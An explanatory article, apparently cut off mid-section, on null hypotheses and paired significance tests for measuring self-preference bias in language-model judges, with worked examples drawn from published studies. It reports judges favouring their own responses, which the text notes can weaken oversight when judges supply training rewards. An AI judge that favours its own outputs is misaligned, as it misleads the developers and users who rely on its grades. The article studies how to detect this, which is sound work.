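# Paired significance tests and null hypotheses for detecting bias in language-model judges

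## Model judges, self-preference and the logic of a significance test

A language-model judge is a large language model that grades text, usually written by other language models. Developers use them because human graders are slow and expensive, and because much of what models write, such as advice, summaries and essays, has no single correct answer to check against. Self-preference is the extra favour a judge gives a response because the judge produced it, beyond what the response's quality earns. To test for this bias, analysts collect many judgments, state precisely what they would look like without bias, and measure how far the real ones differ. They usually use a paired test, which analyses the difference between two measurements taken on each example.

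### What a judge does

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the two basic formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers, then picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it, here from 1 to 10. The default prompts tell the model to act as an impartial judge, write a short explanation and finish with a verdict in a fixed format. The pairwise prompt also tells it not to let the order, length or names of the answers influence its decision. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many models, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores can miss small differences. On MT-Bench, the paper's 80-question test, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the cases where neither side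 called a tie, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%.

Zheng and colleagues printed one GPT-4 judgment of two answers to an arithmetic problem. Benjamin buys five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three copies of a history book at $30 each and two copies of a philosophy book at $45 each, and the task is to find the total cost. Assistant A answered $115 and Assistant B answered $295, but the correct total is $280. GPT-4 first declared B correct and A incorrect. It then correctly calculated the three purchases as $100, $90 and $90, but wrongly added them up to $295 and chose B. When given the same question on its own, GPT-4 reached $280. Zheng and colleagues present the case as a failure at grading mathematics. It also matters for studies of self-preference, because it shows that a judge can choose a bad answer for reasons unrelated to who wrote it.

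A verdict of this kind is a sample. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. An analyst can record the token that came out, or can read the probabilities behind it. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, did the second. They told the judge to reply with only "1" or "2", took the probabilities of those two tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. If "1" has probability 0.63 and "2" has 0.27, the vote probability for the first response is 0.63/0.90 = 0.70. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this quantity as

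$$s_J(x, A, B) = P_J(\text{vote} = A \mid x, A, B),$$

the probability that judge $J$ votes for response $A$ over response $B$ on prompt $x$. Scores allow the same treatment: a judge that puts half its probability on a 4 and half on a 5 has given a 4.5.

Vote probabilities contain information that verdicts omit, since 0.51 and 0.99 both make the same response the more likely winner. But when the judge writes an explanation before voting, as in the bookshop case, the probability depends on that explanation, and another run may produce a different explanation and a different probability.

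The order of the two responses also affects the judge's choice. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the responses, GPT-4 chose a different winner in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Meta's small Llama 2 model in 89%. They therefore showed the judge every pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the two probabilities.

### Why self-preference matters, and how the idea arose

Self-preference can distort both leaderboards and training. *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a benchmark that ranks chat models, uses GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that GPT models ranked slightly higher than in human rankings and Anthropic's Claude models lower. Adding a second judge from Google reduced the gap. In training, developers use model judgments as a reward signal, or have a model critique and revise text according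 to written principles (constitutional AI). Panickssery and colleagues point out that a biased judge used this way would give higher scores to models that resemble it, which weakens its oversight, and that the bias could grow if a model then learns from its own feedback.

Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and compared how often each model won under different judges. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human graders did, Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Because the first two also favoured some other models and the data were limited, the team concluded that it could not determine whether the bias existed. A year later, Panickssery and colleagues linked the effect to self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text written by others. On two datasets of news summaries, GPT-4's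 average vote probability for its own summary was 0.71 and 0.91, where 0.5 would mean no preference, and it could identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well the models recognised their own text, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. The researchers acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality, so some of the preference may have been deserved.

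How much of this self-preference was bias is still disputed. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes GPT-4's lean to familiarity, because judges scored low-perplexity text, which the model finds easy to predict, higher than humans did, regardless of who wrote it. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) uses tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's answer is better, from harmful self-preference. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used human scores to adjust for quality and still found a positive bias in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a negative one in Llama 3 8B. The strongest challenge came from Roytburg and colleagues, who reran four earlier studies and compared each judge's votes for its own inferior answers with its votes for equally inferior answers by other models. Only about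 half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

The newest studies disagree about whether judges favour their own work when it is unlabelled. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference vanished when judges did not know whose work they were scoring, and that labelling a piece of work as the judge's own raised its score. In medicine, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own unlabelled answer higher than outside judges ranked it, and that revealing who wrote the answers slightly reduced the effect. This result depends on the measure, according to the same study, so it is important to be clear about what a test of bias involves.

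### Sixty out of a hundred

Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another model's on 100 different questions and picks its own 60 times. If the two models are equally good at these questions, an unbiased judge would pick its own answer half the time on average. In a real experiment, researchers would have to justify that assumption, since the judge may have written the better answers. Even if the assumption holds, an unbiased judge could pick its own answer 60 times by chance, just as a fair coin sometimes gives 60 heads in 100 flips.

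The null hypothesis is the precise statement of "no bias" that the data may or may not contradict. Here it is that each comparison goes to the judge's own answer with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A test statistic measures how far the data lie from what the null hypothesis predicts, and the usual choice is the observed departure divided by its standard error. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates, over repeated samples. For a proportion $p$ in $n$ independent comparisons it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which comes to 0.05 when $p$ is 0.5 and $n$ is 100. So

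$$z = \frac{0.60 - 0.50}{0.05} = 2,$$

and the judge's score lies two standard errors above an even split.

The p-value turns this distance into a probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the probability that the test statistic would be at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the calculation, including the null hypothesis, were correct. A fair coin gives exactly 60 heads in 100 tosses with probability 0.011, but the p-value also includes the probability of 61 or more heads, which brings the total to 0.028.

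This is a one-sided p-value. It suits the null hypothesis that the judge picks its own answer *at most* half the time, which only an excess of self-votes can contradict. The null hypothesis of a two-sided test is that the rate is exactly one half, so results of 40 or fewer count as equally extreme and the p-value doubles to 0.057. Greenland and colleagues reject the common advice always to use two-sided tests. They consider a one-sided test appropriate when the question has a direction, provided the analyst says so and gives the reason. Roytburg and colleagues chose a one-sided null for self-preference, so their test cannot detect a judge that marks its own work down, as Llama 3 8B seems to. The analyst also has to choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it to fit the result doubles the rate of false alarms.

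By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant, and reject the null hypothesis, when the p-value is 0.05 or less. For the judge with 60 self-votes, whether the result is significant depends on which version of the two-sided test is used. *binomial ztest* (2023), a short script in the statistical language R, runs several versions on the same numbers. The exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.057, the bell-curve approximation gives 0.046, and the approximation with a standard correction for whole-number counts gives 0.057. The American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) introduced in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, warns against basing a conclusion only on whether a p-value crosses a threshold.

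A test with a cut-off can go wrong in two ways. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a false positive; failing to reject a false one is a false negative. With 100 comparisons, the exact two-sided test rejects at 61 or more self-votes, or at 39 or fewer. A perfectly fair judge lands there about 3.5% of the time. But a judge that truly picks its own answer at a rate of 60% lands there only about 46% of the time, so this experiment would miss a fairly large bias more often than it caught it. (The chance of catching it is the power of the test.)

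A confidence interval is more informative than the test result alone. Using the observed proportion, the standard error is 0.049, and going 1.96 standard errors either side of that proportion gives a 95% interval from 0.504 to 0.696. The values inside are roughly those that a two-sided test at the 0.05 level would not reject. They range from a negligible preference to one where the judge picks its own answer about 70% of the time. If the assumptions hold, intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated experiments, but that does not mean this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Readers often miss this distinction. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with p-values, but still trust intervals too much.

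### What a p-value is not

A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true, so it cannot give the probability that the hypothesis is true. The most common mistake is to read a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance that the null is true. Real Statistics' *Bayesian Binomial Hypothesis Testing* gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60 times in 100. If the coin is fair, the probability of exactly 60 heads is 0.0108. If every rate of heads from 0 to 1 was equally likely beforehand, the probability is 0.0099. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.913, which slightly favours the fair coin, and someone who began with even odds would now put the chance that the coin is fair at 52%. With starting assumptions that lean towards high rates of heads, the ratio is about 1.6 in favour of a loaded coin. The probability of the null therefore depends on what one believed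 before the experiment, which a p-value does not take into account.

A p-value also does not measure the size of a bias. A judge that picks its own answer in 5,100 of 10,000 comparisons has a $z$ of 2 and nearly the same p-value as the judge that did so in 60 of 100, although its bias is one percentage point instead of ten. A large p-value does not show that a judge is fair, because a biased judge might also have produced data that a fair judge could easily have produced. And because the calculation depends on all of the test's assumptions, a small p-value can result from a bad assumption as well as from bias, for instance when the analyst ran many tests and reported only the one that gave a small p-value.

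### The analyst's choices

The earlier example skipped most of the work by assuming that the two models were equally good. An analyst with real data must first decide what to hold fixed so that a fair judge and a biased one would give different results. That decision largely determines the pairing, which is the choice of a second measurement to subtract, on each example, from the judge's vote for its own response.

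The standard error formula above treats the 100 comparisons as independent, but five comparisons on each of 20 prompts may carry much less information than one on each of 100 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives general recommendations for this kind of analysis of model evaluations, which can also be applied to tests of judge bias. The analyst can then use the standard error to calculate how many examples are needed to detect a bias large enough to matter, preferably before paying for the judgments. When the analyst interprets the result, the estimate and its interval deserve more attention than whether the result is significant, as does the number of judges and datasets tried.

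## Stating "no bias" as a null hypothesis

"The judge is unbiased" can mean that the judge picks its own response half the time, that it picks its own response as often as that response is better, or that it recognises the better response equally often regardless of who wrote it. These are different null hypotheses, and the same judgments can contradict one while fitting another perfectly.

### An even split

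The example of 60 self-votes in 100 used the simplest null. Write $o_J$ for the judge's own response to a prompt $x$, and $o_R$ for the reference response, which is the other model's response in the comparison. The judge's self-vote rate is its average vote probability for its own response,

$$\text{SP} = \mathbb{E}_x[s_J(x, o_J, o_R)],$$

and the null hypothesis is SP = 0.5. An analyst can test it without knowing anything about the quality of the responses. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* used it to plan its sample size: about 114 comparisons give a 90% chance of detecting a judge that picks its own answer 65% of the time instead of 50%.

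The same study's results show the problem with a null of 50%. Eight models answered 620 clinical questions, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, which is nearly the maximum. But the eight judges ranked Opus first in 69.3% of judgments, so most of its preferences for its own answers were probably deserved. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models placed their own answers above a competitor's only 30.2% and 18.8% of the time, so they look biased against themselves when measured against 50%. Yet both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 0.73 and 0.32 positions, so comparing these two judges with 50% gives the wrong direction of bias.

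The self-vote rate can also vary widely with the quality of the judge's own work. In a second experiment, the models ranked simulated doctor-patient consultations that were cut off after two, four, six or eight turns. The larger Qwen model's consultations ranked first overall at two turns and last at eight, and its self-vote rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. A test against 50% would suggest strong self-preference in the short consultations and strong self-deprecation in the long ones. At every length, though, the model ranked its own consultations higher than the other judges ranked them.

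The same problem arises with scores. The matching null hypothesis is that a judge gives its own work and other models' work the same average score. Chae and colleagues found the largest gap in Kimi K2.6, which gave its own work an average of 4.88 out of 7 and other models' work 3.79, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's work among the best.

Panickssery and colleagues rule out such differences in quality by defining self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than other texts that human annotators consider equally good. Without evidence of equal quality, the analyst needs a different benchmark.

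### The win rate by gold labels

A gold label is a verdict on which response is better, taken from outside the tested judge. It can come from an answer key, from running code against tests, from people or from other models. Let $G$ be 1 when the gold label favours the judge's response and 0 when it favours the reference response. The average of $G$ is the judge's win rate, which Roytburg and colleagues write as Acc. They define

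$$\text{Bias} = \text{SP} - \text{Acc},$$

and the second null hypothesis is that this difference is zero.

It helps to split the examples into those the judge won and those it lost. The earned self-vote rate, $e$, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own response when the gold label says it is the better one. The unearned self-vote rate, $u$, is the same average when the gold label says it is the worse one. The overall self-vote rate is the weighted average of the two:

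$$\text{SP} = \text{Acc} \cdot e + (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot u.$$

Subtracting Acc from both sides gives

$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot u - \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - e).$$

The first term counts the unearned votes the judge gave itself, and the second counts the votes it had earned but gave to the other model. Suppose a judge has a win rate of 0.7, an earned rate of 0.9 and an unearned rate of 0.4. In 1,000 comparisons, it wins 700 and votes for itself in 630 of them. It loses the other 300 and votes for itself in 120 of them. It therefore has 750 self-votes but only 700 wins, a bias of 5 percentage points. The difference of 50 votes equals the 120 unearned votes minus the 70 earned votes it gave to the other model.

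Because the formula subtracts one kind of error from the other, a poor judge can have a bias of zero. If the same judge had an earned rate of 0.8 and an unearned rate of 0.467, it would make 140 errors of each kind and satisfy the null exactly, even though it would prefer its own inferior response in almost half of its losses. The bias also cannot exceed the share of comparisons the judge loses, so a judge that wins 95% of its comparisons cannot have a bias above 5 points, even if it always votes for itself.

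Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, applied this null to tasks without an answer key. They drew 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods) and a German-to-English translation set. For each example, the judge compared its own response with another model's, in both orders, and the response with the higher average probability won. Three models from other families, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, supplied the gold labels by majority vote. The bias score was the judge's win rate under its own verdicts minus its win rate under the gold labels.

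On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own responses to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time. That is more than half, but its responses were better 54.5% of the time according to the gold labels, so the judge chose them slightly less often than it should have. Chen and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 models of several sizes against the same Llama model. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, had a bias of 41.7 points, and the 14-billion-parameter version had a bias of 2.1 points. They concluded that larger models have less self-preference, and suggested that larger models judge quality more accurately.

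### A judge that votes at random

The second half of that explanation may be enough on its own. Suppose a judge ignores what it reads and votes at random, so that its self-vote rate is 0.5 whatever it wrote. If its responses win 30% of comparisons by gold labels, then

$$\text{Bias} = 0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2,$$

or 20 points, although the judge has no preference for itself or for anything else. In terms of the two kinds of error, it collects 35 unearned votes per 100 comparisons and misses only 15 earned ones, simply because it loses more often than it wins. A larger sample does not help. It makes the test more certain to reject the null, and the rejection is correct as arithmetic, since the self-vote rate really does differ from the win rate. The mistake is to call the difference self-preference.

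A random voter whose responses won 70% of comparisons would have a bias of −20 points. A judge that votes at random in a fraction $\lambda$ of cases and follows the gold label in the rest has a bias of $\lambda(0.5 - \text{Acc})$. Noise therefore makes weak models look biased toward their own responses and strong models look biased against them. A judge that always picks the first response has the same average bias as a random voter when it judges each pair in both orders.

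A random voter would match the smallest Qwen model's 41.7 points if the model won 8.3% of comparisons under the gold labels, which is plausible against an opponent 140 times its size. Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed Chen and colleagues' released data. Over 1,476 AlpacaEval comparisons that this model lost, its average vote probability for its own response was 49.8%, close to an even split. The average was 0.2 points higher for equally inferior responses by other models, so the model showed no sign of favouring itself on these examples.

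Random votes also undermine a test that uses no gold labels. Panickssery and colleagues found that when two models judged the same pairs of summaries, their average votes for themselves added up to more than 1, and took this as evidence of self-preference even without human ratings. If the two judges agreed about quality, their averages would add up to exactly 1, for example 0.8 and 0.2. But if the stronger model gives itself a deserved 0.8 and the weaker one votes at random, averaging 0.5, the sum is 1.3. A sum above 1 therefore shows that the judges disagree, which can happen without either favouring itself.

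### Looking only at the losses

An analyst can study unearned votes, the harmful part of self-preference, separately. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* did so on tasks with checkable answers: 500 mathematics problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a knowledge test, and the programming tasks of MBPP+, where tests determine whether the code works. Eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma families judged their own answers against those of the same seven opponents, which ranged from the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 to GPT-4o. The judges saw each pair in both orders and either chose an answer or called a tie. To measure harmful self-preference, the researchers kept only the cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, and counted how often the judge still chose its own.

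On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 55.2% of all comparisons but in 86.2% of those where only the opponent was right, the highest rate of any judge. Yet when exactly one answer was correct and it chose its own, that choice was right 97.3% of the time. Both figures can be true because its answer was rarely the only wrong one. Across the judges, models that were better at a task also tended to prefer their own wrong answers more often.

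The 86.2% is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average of seven rates, one per opponent. Five of them were 100%, while the rates against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small were 53.3% and 50.0%. A strong model rarely fails on a problem that a weak one solves, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few problems. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment, they had only 20 losses for this judge on MATH500 and found an unearned self-vote rate of 54.1%. They averaged vote probabilities instead of counting verdicts, which may explain part of the difference.

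The right null value is also unclear. A perfect judge would have an unearned rate of 0, and one that voted at random would have a rate of 50%. An unbiased but fallible judge could easily exceed 50%, because a model that made a mistake while solving a problem may repeat it while grading and accept the wrong answer whoever wrote it. When the researchers let Qwen2.5-7B reason in writing before its verdict, its rate on MATH500 fell from 56.9% to 19.3%. Reasoning may have reduced its self-preference, or only its mathematical errors. Roytburg and colleagues took their baseline from the same judge's votes for other models' inferior responses.

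*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the losses differently, borrowing a null called equal opportunity from research on algorithmic fairness. Equal opportunity requires a classifier to find the positive cases equally often in every group. Here, the judge must recognise the better response equally often whether the judge or another model wrote it. In the notation above, the null is $e = 1 - u$, and the bias is $e + u - 1$. A judge that votes at random satisfies the null because it recognises half of the better responses in both groups.

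The study applied this measure to human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. People preferred GPT-4's response in 1,960 comparisons, and GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of them, or 94.5%. They preferred the other model's response in 278, and GPT-4 agreed in 118 of them, or 42.4%, which is 52 points lower. Yet these counts almost satisfy the gold-label null, since GPT-4 preferred its own response in 89.9% of all the comparisons and people preferred it in 87.6%, a bias of 2.3 points.

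| Judge | SP − 0.5 | SP − Acc | $e + u - 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge, wins 90% | +40 | 0 | 0 |
| Random voter, wins 30% | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Random voter, wins 70% | 0 | −20 | 0 |
| Worked example ($e$ = 0.9, $u$ = 0.4), wins 70% | +25 | +5 | +30 |
| GPT-4 in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* | +39.9 | +2.3 | +52.0 |

*Departure from each null, in percentage points.*

Neither 2.3 nor 52 directly measures GPT-4's self-preference. The 2.3 figure could not have exceeded 12.4 points, because GPT-4 won so often. Treating 52 as the size of the self-preference assumes that the better response is equally easy to recognise in both groups. But when a strong model loses to a weaker one, the two responses may well be close in quality, and then any judge would agree with people less often.

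### Errors in the gold labels

Some of those 278 losses may also have been wins that people labelled wrongly. Suppose a perfect judge truly wins 90 of 100 comparisons, and the gold labels are wrong in a random 10% of cases. Then 9 of the 90 wins are labelled as losses, and 9 of the 10 losses keep the correct label. The judge has 18 apparent losses, and it correctly votes for itself in half of them. This perfect judge therefore has an unearned self-vote rate of 50% and an equal-opportunity bias of 49 points.

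The gold-label null suffers less, but it suffers too. In this example the judge votes for itself 90% of the time and has an apparent win rate of 82%, so its measured bias is 8 points. In general, if a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong regardless of which response is better, then

$$\text{measured bias} = \text{true bias} + \varepsilon(2\,\text{Acc} - 1),$$

where Acc is the true win rate. Random label errors thus add to the apparent bias of judges that usually win and subtract from that of judges that usually lose. Random votes by the judge do the opposite.

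Errors in model-made labels are not random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Using one model's answers as the answer key for the others overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same provider.

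If the same happens in pairwise comparisons, gold labels from models can raise or lower the measured bias. Gold judges that share the tested judge's errors or preferences will give its responses too many wins and hide real self-preference, while those that resemble the reference model will give it too few wins and make a fair judge look biased. The null hypothesis effectively becomes that the judge favours its own responses no more than the gold judges favour them. Chen and colleagues tested no models from the gold judges' families and expected the remaining biases to roughly cancel across the three gold judges, but similar errors would not cancel.

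They also compared their gold labels with human labels on 100 AlpacaEval instructions. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's win rate against the 8-billion-parameter version was 66% under the gold labels and 63% under the human labels. The two sets of labels disagreed on 26 instructions, but most of these disagreements cancelled out in the overall win rate. They may not cancel out in an unearned self-vote rate, which depends on which individual comparisons count as losses. With 26 disagreements in 100 comparisons, the 3-point gap also has a standard error of about 5 points, so the check cannot rule out a label error larger than the 2.1-point bias that the team reported for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model.

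Answer keys and human labels also contain errors. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) relabelled part of MMLU by hand and found errors in a non-negligible share of the questions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human verdicts are an unreliable gold standard, partly because annotators have their own biases and often disagree. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends using a smaller set of trusted human labels to estimate how often a cheaper source is wrong, then correcting for that error rate.

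### What to write down before seeing the data

"No bias" can be defined in many ways, so an analyst who chooses a definition after seeing the results can often find one that the data contradict. To prevent this, the analyst needs to write down four choices before seeing the results.

The first is the quantity to estimate. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 positions higher. Details of the calculation also matter. A judge that gives its own response a probability of 0.51 every time has a self-vote rate of 51% if the analyst averages probabilities, and 100% if the analyst counts the more likely response as the winner. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* counts opposite verdicts in the two presentation orders as a tie. Under that rule, an unbiased judge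 that flips a coin for each verdict would choose its own response in only 25% of comparisons, rather than 50%.

The analyst also has to define the population of examples by choosing the prompts, the reference models and the cases to leave out. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86.4% of the time against Mistral-7B and 15.8% against GPT-4o, so its average self-vote rate depends on which opponents are included. The effect of bias on votes also depends on the opponents. Chen and colleagues model a judge's vote probability as $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\delta$ is the difference in quality, $b$ is the judge's bias and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A bias of $b = 0.5$ adds 12 points to the judge's probability of voting for itself when the responses are equally good, but only 2 points when its own is far better ($\delta = 3$). Exclusions can change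 the population too. When the team dropped every comparison in which Claude-3.5-Haiku's choice depended on the order of the responses, only 53.6% of the comparisons remained, and the result applies only to those.

A one-sided null hypothesis of "bias at most zero" suits an analyst who only wants to know whether a judge is safe to use on its own outputs. An analyst who plans to correct a leaderboard needs a two-sided test, because a judge that underrates its own outputs also distorts the ranking. If the benchmark is the gold-label win rate, a one-sided test is most likely to give a false positive for weak models, because their random votes push the measured bias upwards.

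The last choice is the null value, which is usually zero, but imperfect labels can make zero unrealistic. If a judge truly wins 80% of its comparisons and 5% of the labels are wrong at random, the label errors alone create an apparent bias of 3 points, and a large enough experiment will find it significant. The analyst can instead set a margin, the largest bias that would not matter in practice, and test whether the judge's bias exceeds it. Showing that the bias lies within the margin takes a separate test. A complete null hypothesis might then read: on instructions drawn at random from AlpacaEval, against responses from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the judge's vote probability for its own response, averaged over both orders, is at most 3 points higher than its win rate under majority human vote.

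## Why examples are paired, and which paired test to use

A judge's votes depend on the question as well as on who wrote the answer. Whoever wrote the losing answer, a judge may vote for it when its mistake is subtle but rarely will when the mistake is obvious. If an analyst measured a judge's votes for its own losing answers on one set of questions and its votes for another model's losing answers on a different set, part of the gap between the two rates would come from which questions were in each set. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this to exams. If one student scores 60% on last year's exam and another scores 50% on this year's, last year's may have been easier, so the same gap on a single exam would be better evidence of a difference between the students. A paired design takes both measurements on every example, so both rates come from the same questions.

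### What pairing does to the standard error

Let $A_i$ be the first measurement on example $i$, such as the judge's vote for its own answer, and $B_i$ the second, such as its vote for another model's answer. The estimated bias is $\bar{A} - \bar{B}$, which equals the average of the $n$ differences $A_i - B_i$, so pairing affects only the estimate's standard error.

In the simplest case, each example adds the same amount $h_i$ to both measurements:

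$$A_i = a + h_i + u_i, \qquad B_i = b + h_i + v_i,$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are unrelated noise. Subtracting gives $A_i - B_i = (a - b) + u_i - v_i$, and $h_i$ is gone. Real examples rarely affect both measurements equally, but the general formula needs only that they tend to move together. With $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ as the two means,

$$\text{Var}(A - B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\big((A - \mu_A) - (B - \mu_B)\big)^2\big] = \text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(A, B).$$

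Expanding the square produces the two variances and a cross term. The cross term contains the average product of the two deviations, which is the covariance. It is positive when examples that raise one measurement also tend to raise the other. The two standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(A - B)}{n}}.$$

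If $A$ and $B$ have equal variances and a correlation of $\rho$, the paired variance is $1 - \rho$ times the unpaired one, so an unpaired analysis needs $1/(1 - \rho)$ times as many examples for the same precision. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) checked this on 40 pairs of models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many examples as the paired test, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39 across the 40 pairs, in line with the theory.

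When two sets of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the variance in half. The covariance is 1/24, so the variance falls from 1/6 to 1/6 − 2/24 = 1/12. Miller works through this case but mistakenly reports a cut of one third, from 1/6 to 1/9.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge's answers lost to a reference response on 200 questions, according to the gold labels. For each question, the analyst also has a proxy response, a third model's answer that stands in for the judge's own and lost to the same reference response. The judge compares the reference response with its own answer, and then with the proxy response. An answer gets the judge's vote if its vote probability, averaged over both presentation orders, is above one half.

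| | Votes for the proxy response | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes for its own answer | 56 | 36 | 92 |
| Does not | 18 | 90 | 108 |
| Total | 74 | 126 | 200 |

The judge votes for its own losing answers 46% of the time and for the proxy's 37% of the time, a difference of 9 points. A yes-or-no measurement with mean $p$ has variance $p(1 - p)$, so the two variances are 0.2484 and 0.2331. The unpaired standard error is $\sqrt{0.4815/200} = 0.049$, or 4.9 points. That gives $z = 1.83$ and a two-sided p-value of 0.067.

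The judge voted for both losing answers on 28% of the questions. If the two votes were unrelated, it would have done so on about 0.46 × 0.37 = 17%. The difference, 0.2800 − 0.1702 = 0.1098, is the covariance. Subtracting twice the covariance from the sum of the two variances gives the variance of the paired difference, 0.4815 − 0.2196 = 0.2619. The standard error is therefore $\sqrt{0.2619/200} = 0.036$, or 3.6 points, which gives $z = 2.49$ and a p-value of 0.013. The 95% interval is 1.9 to 16.1 points, compared with −0.6 to 18.6 for the unpaired test. The correlation is 0.46, so an unpaired experiment would need about 370 questions in each condition to be as precise.

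### When pairing gains little or nothing

With the same totals, the judge could instead have voted for both losing answers on only 34 questions, for its own alone on 58, for the proxy's alone on 40 and for neither on 68. The difference would still be 9 points, but the covariance would be almost zero, so the paired standard error would rise to 4.9 points and the p-value to about 0.07. Pairing helps only to the extent that the two measurements rise and fall together across examples. In a bias study they usually should, because both measurements share the same judge, question and often reference response.

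Sampling one verdict per comparison weakens the correlation between paired results, because each verdict adds independent chance variation that does not cancel in the difference. Suppose, as in Miller's case, that vote probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and paired probabilities have a correlation of 0.5. If the analyst records the probabilities themselves, pairing cuts the variance of the difference from 1/6 to 1/12. With one sampled verdict per comparison, pairing cuts the variance only from 1/2 to 5/12. On 200 questions, the paired standard error is 4.6 percentage points with sampled verdicts, compared with 2.0 with recorded probabilities.

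Wang measured this chance variation on tests of correctness and found that in paired comparisons it was usually larger than the variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging many answers per problem in the paired comparison reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Wang's data contain no judge votes, but the same reasoning applies to any judge whose verdict changes from run to run.

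A negative covariance makes the paired standard error larger than the unpaired one, so ignoring the pairing is a serious mistake. This can happen when someone compares a judge's votes for itself with its votes for its opponent in the same comparisons. In the earlier case of 60 self-votes in 100, the rates are 60% and 40%, a gap of 20 points. Treating them as separate samples gives a standard error of 6.9 points and $z = 2.9$. But each vote for one side is a vote lost by the other, so the correlation is −1 and the correct standard error is 9.8 points, which brings $z$ back to about 2.

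Some data have no natural pairs. Chae and colleagues had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, and each model did this 30 times. Every model then judged all 300 selections. The team compared each judge's scores for its own 30 selections with its scores for the other 270 using Welch's t-test, an unpaired test that allows the two groups to have different variances. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored its own selections 0.52 points higher (p = 0.35), and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher (p < 0.001). The sample sizes were equal and the gaps nearly equal, so the difference in p-values must come from how widely the scores varied.

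### What counts as a pair

A pair should hold fixed whatever the analyst wants to rule out. Bias studies do this in three main ways.

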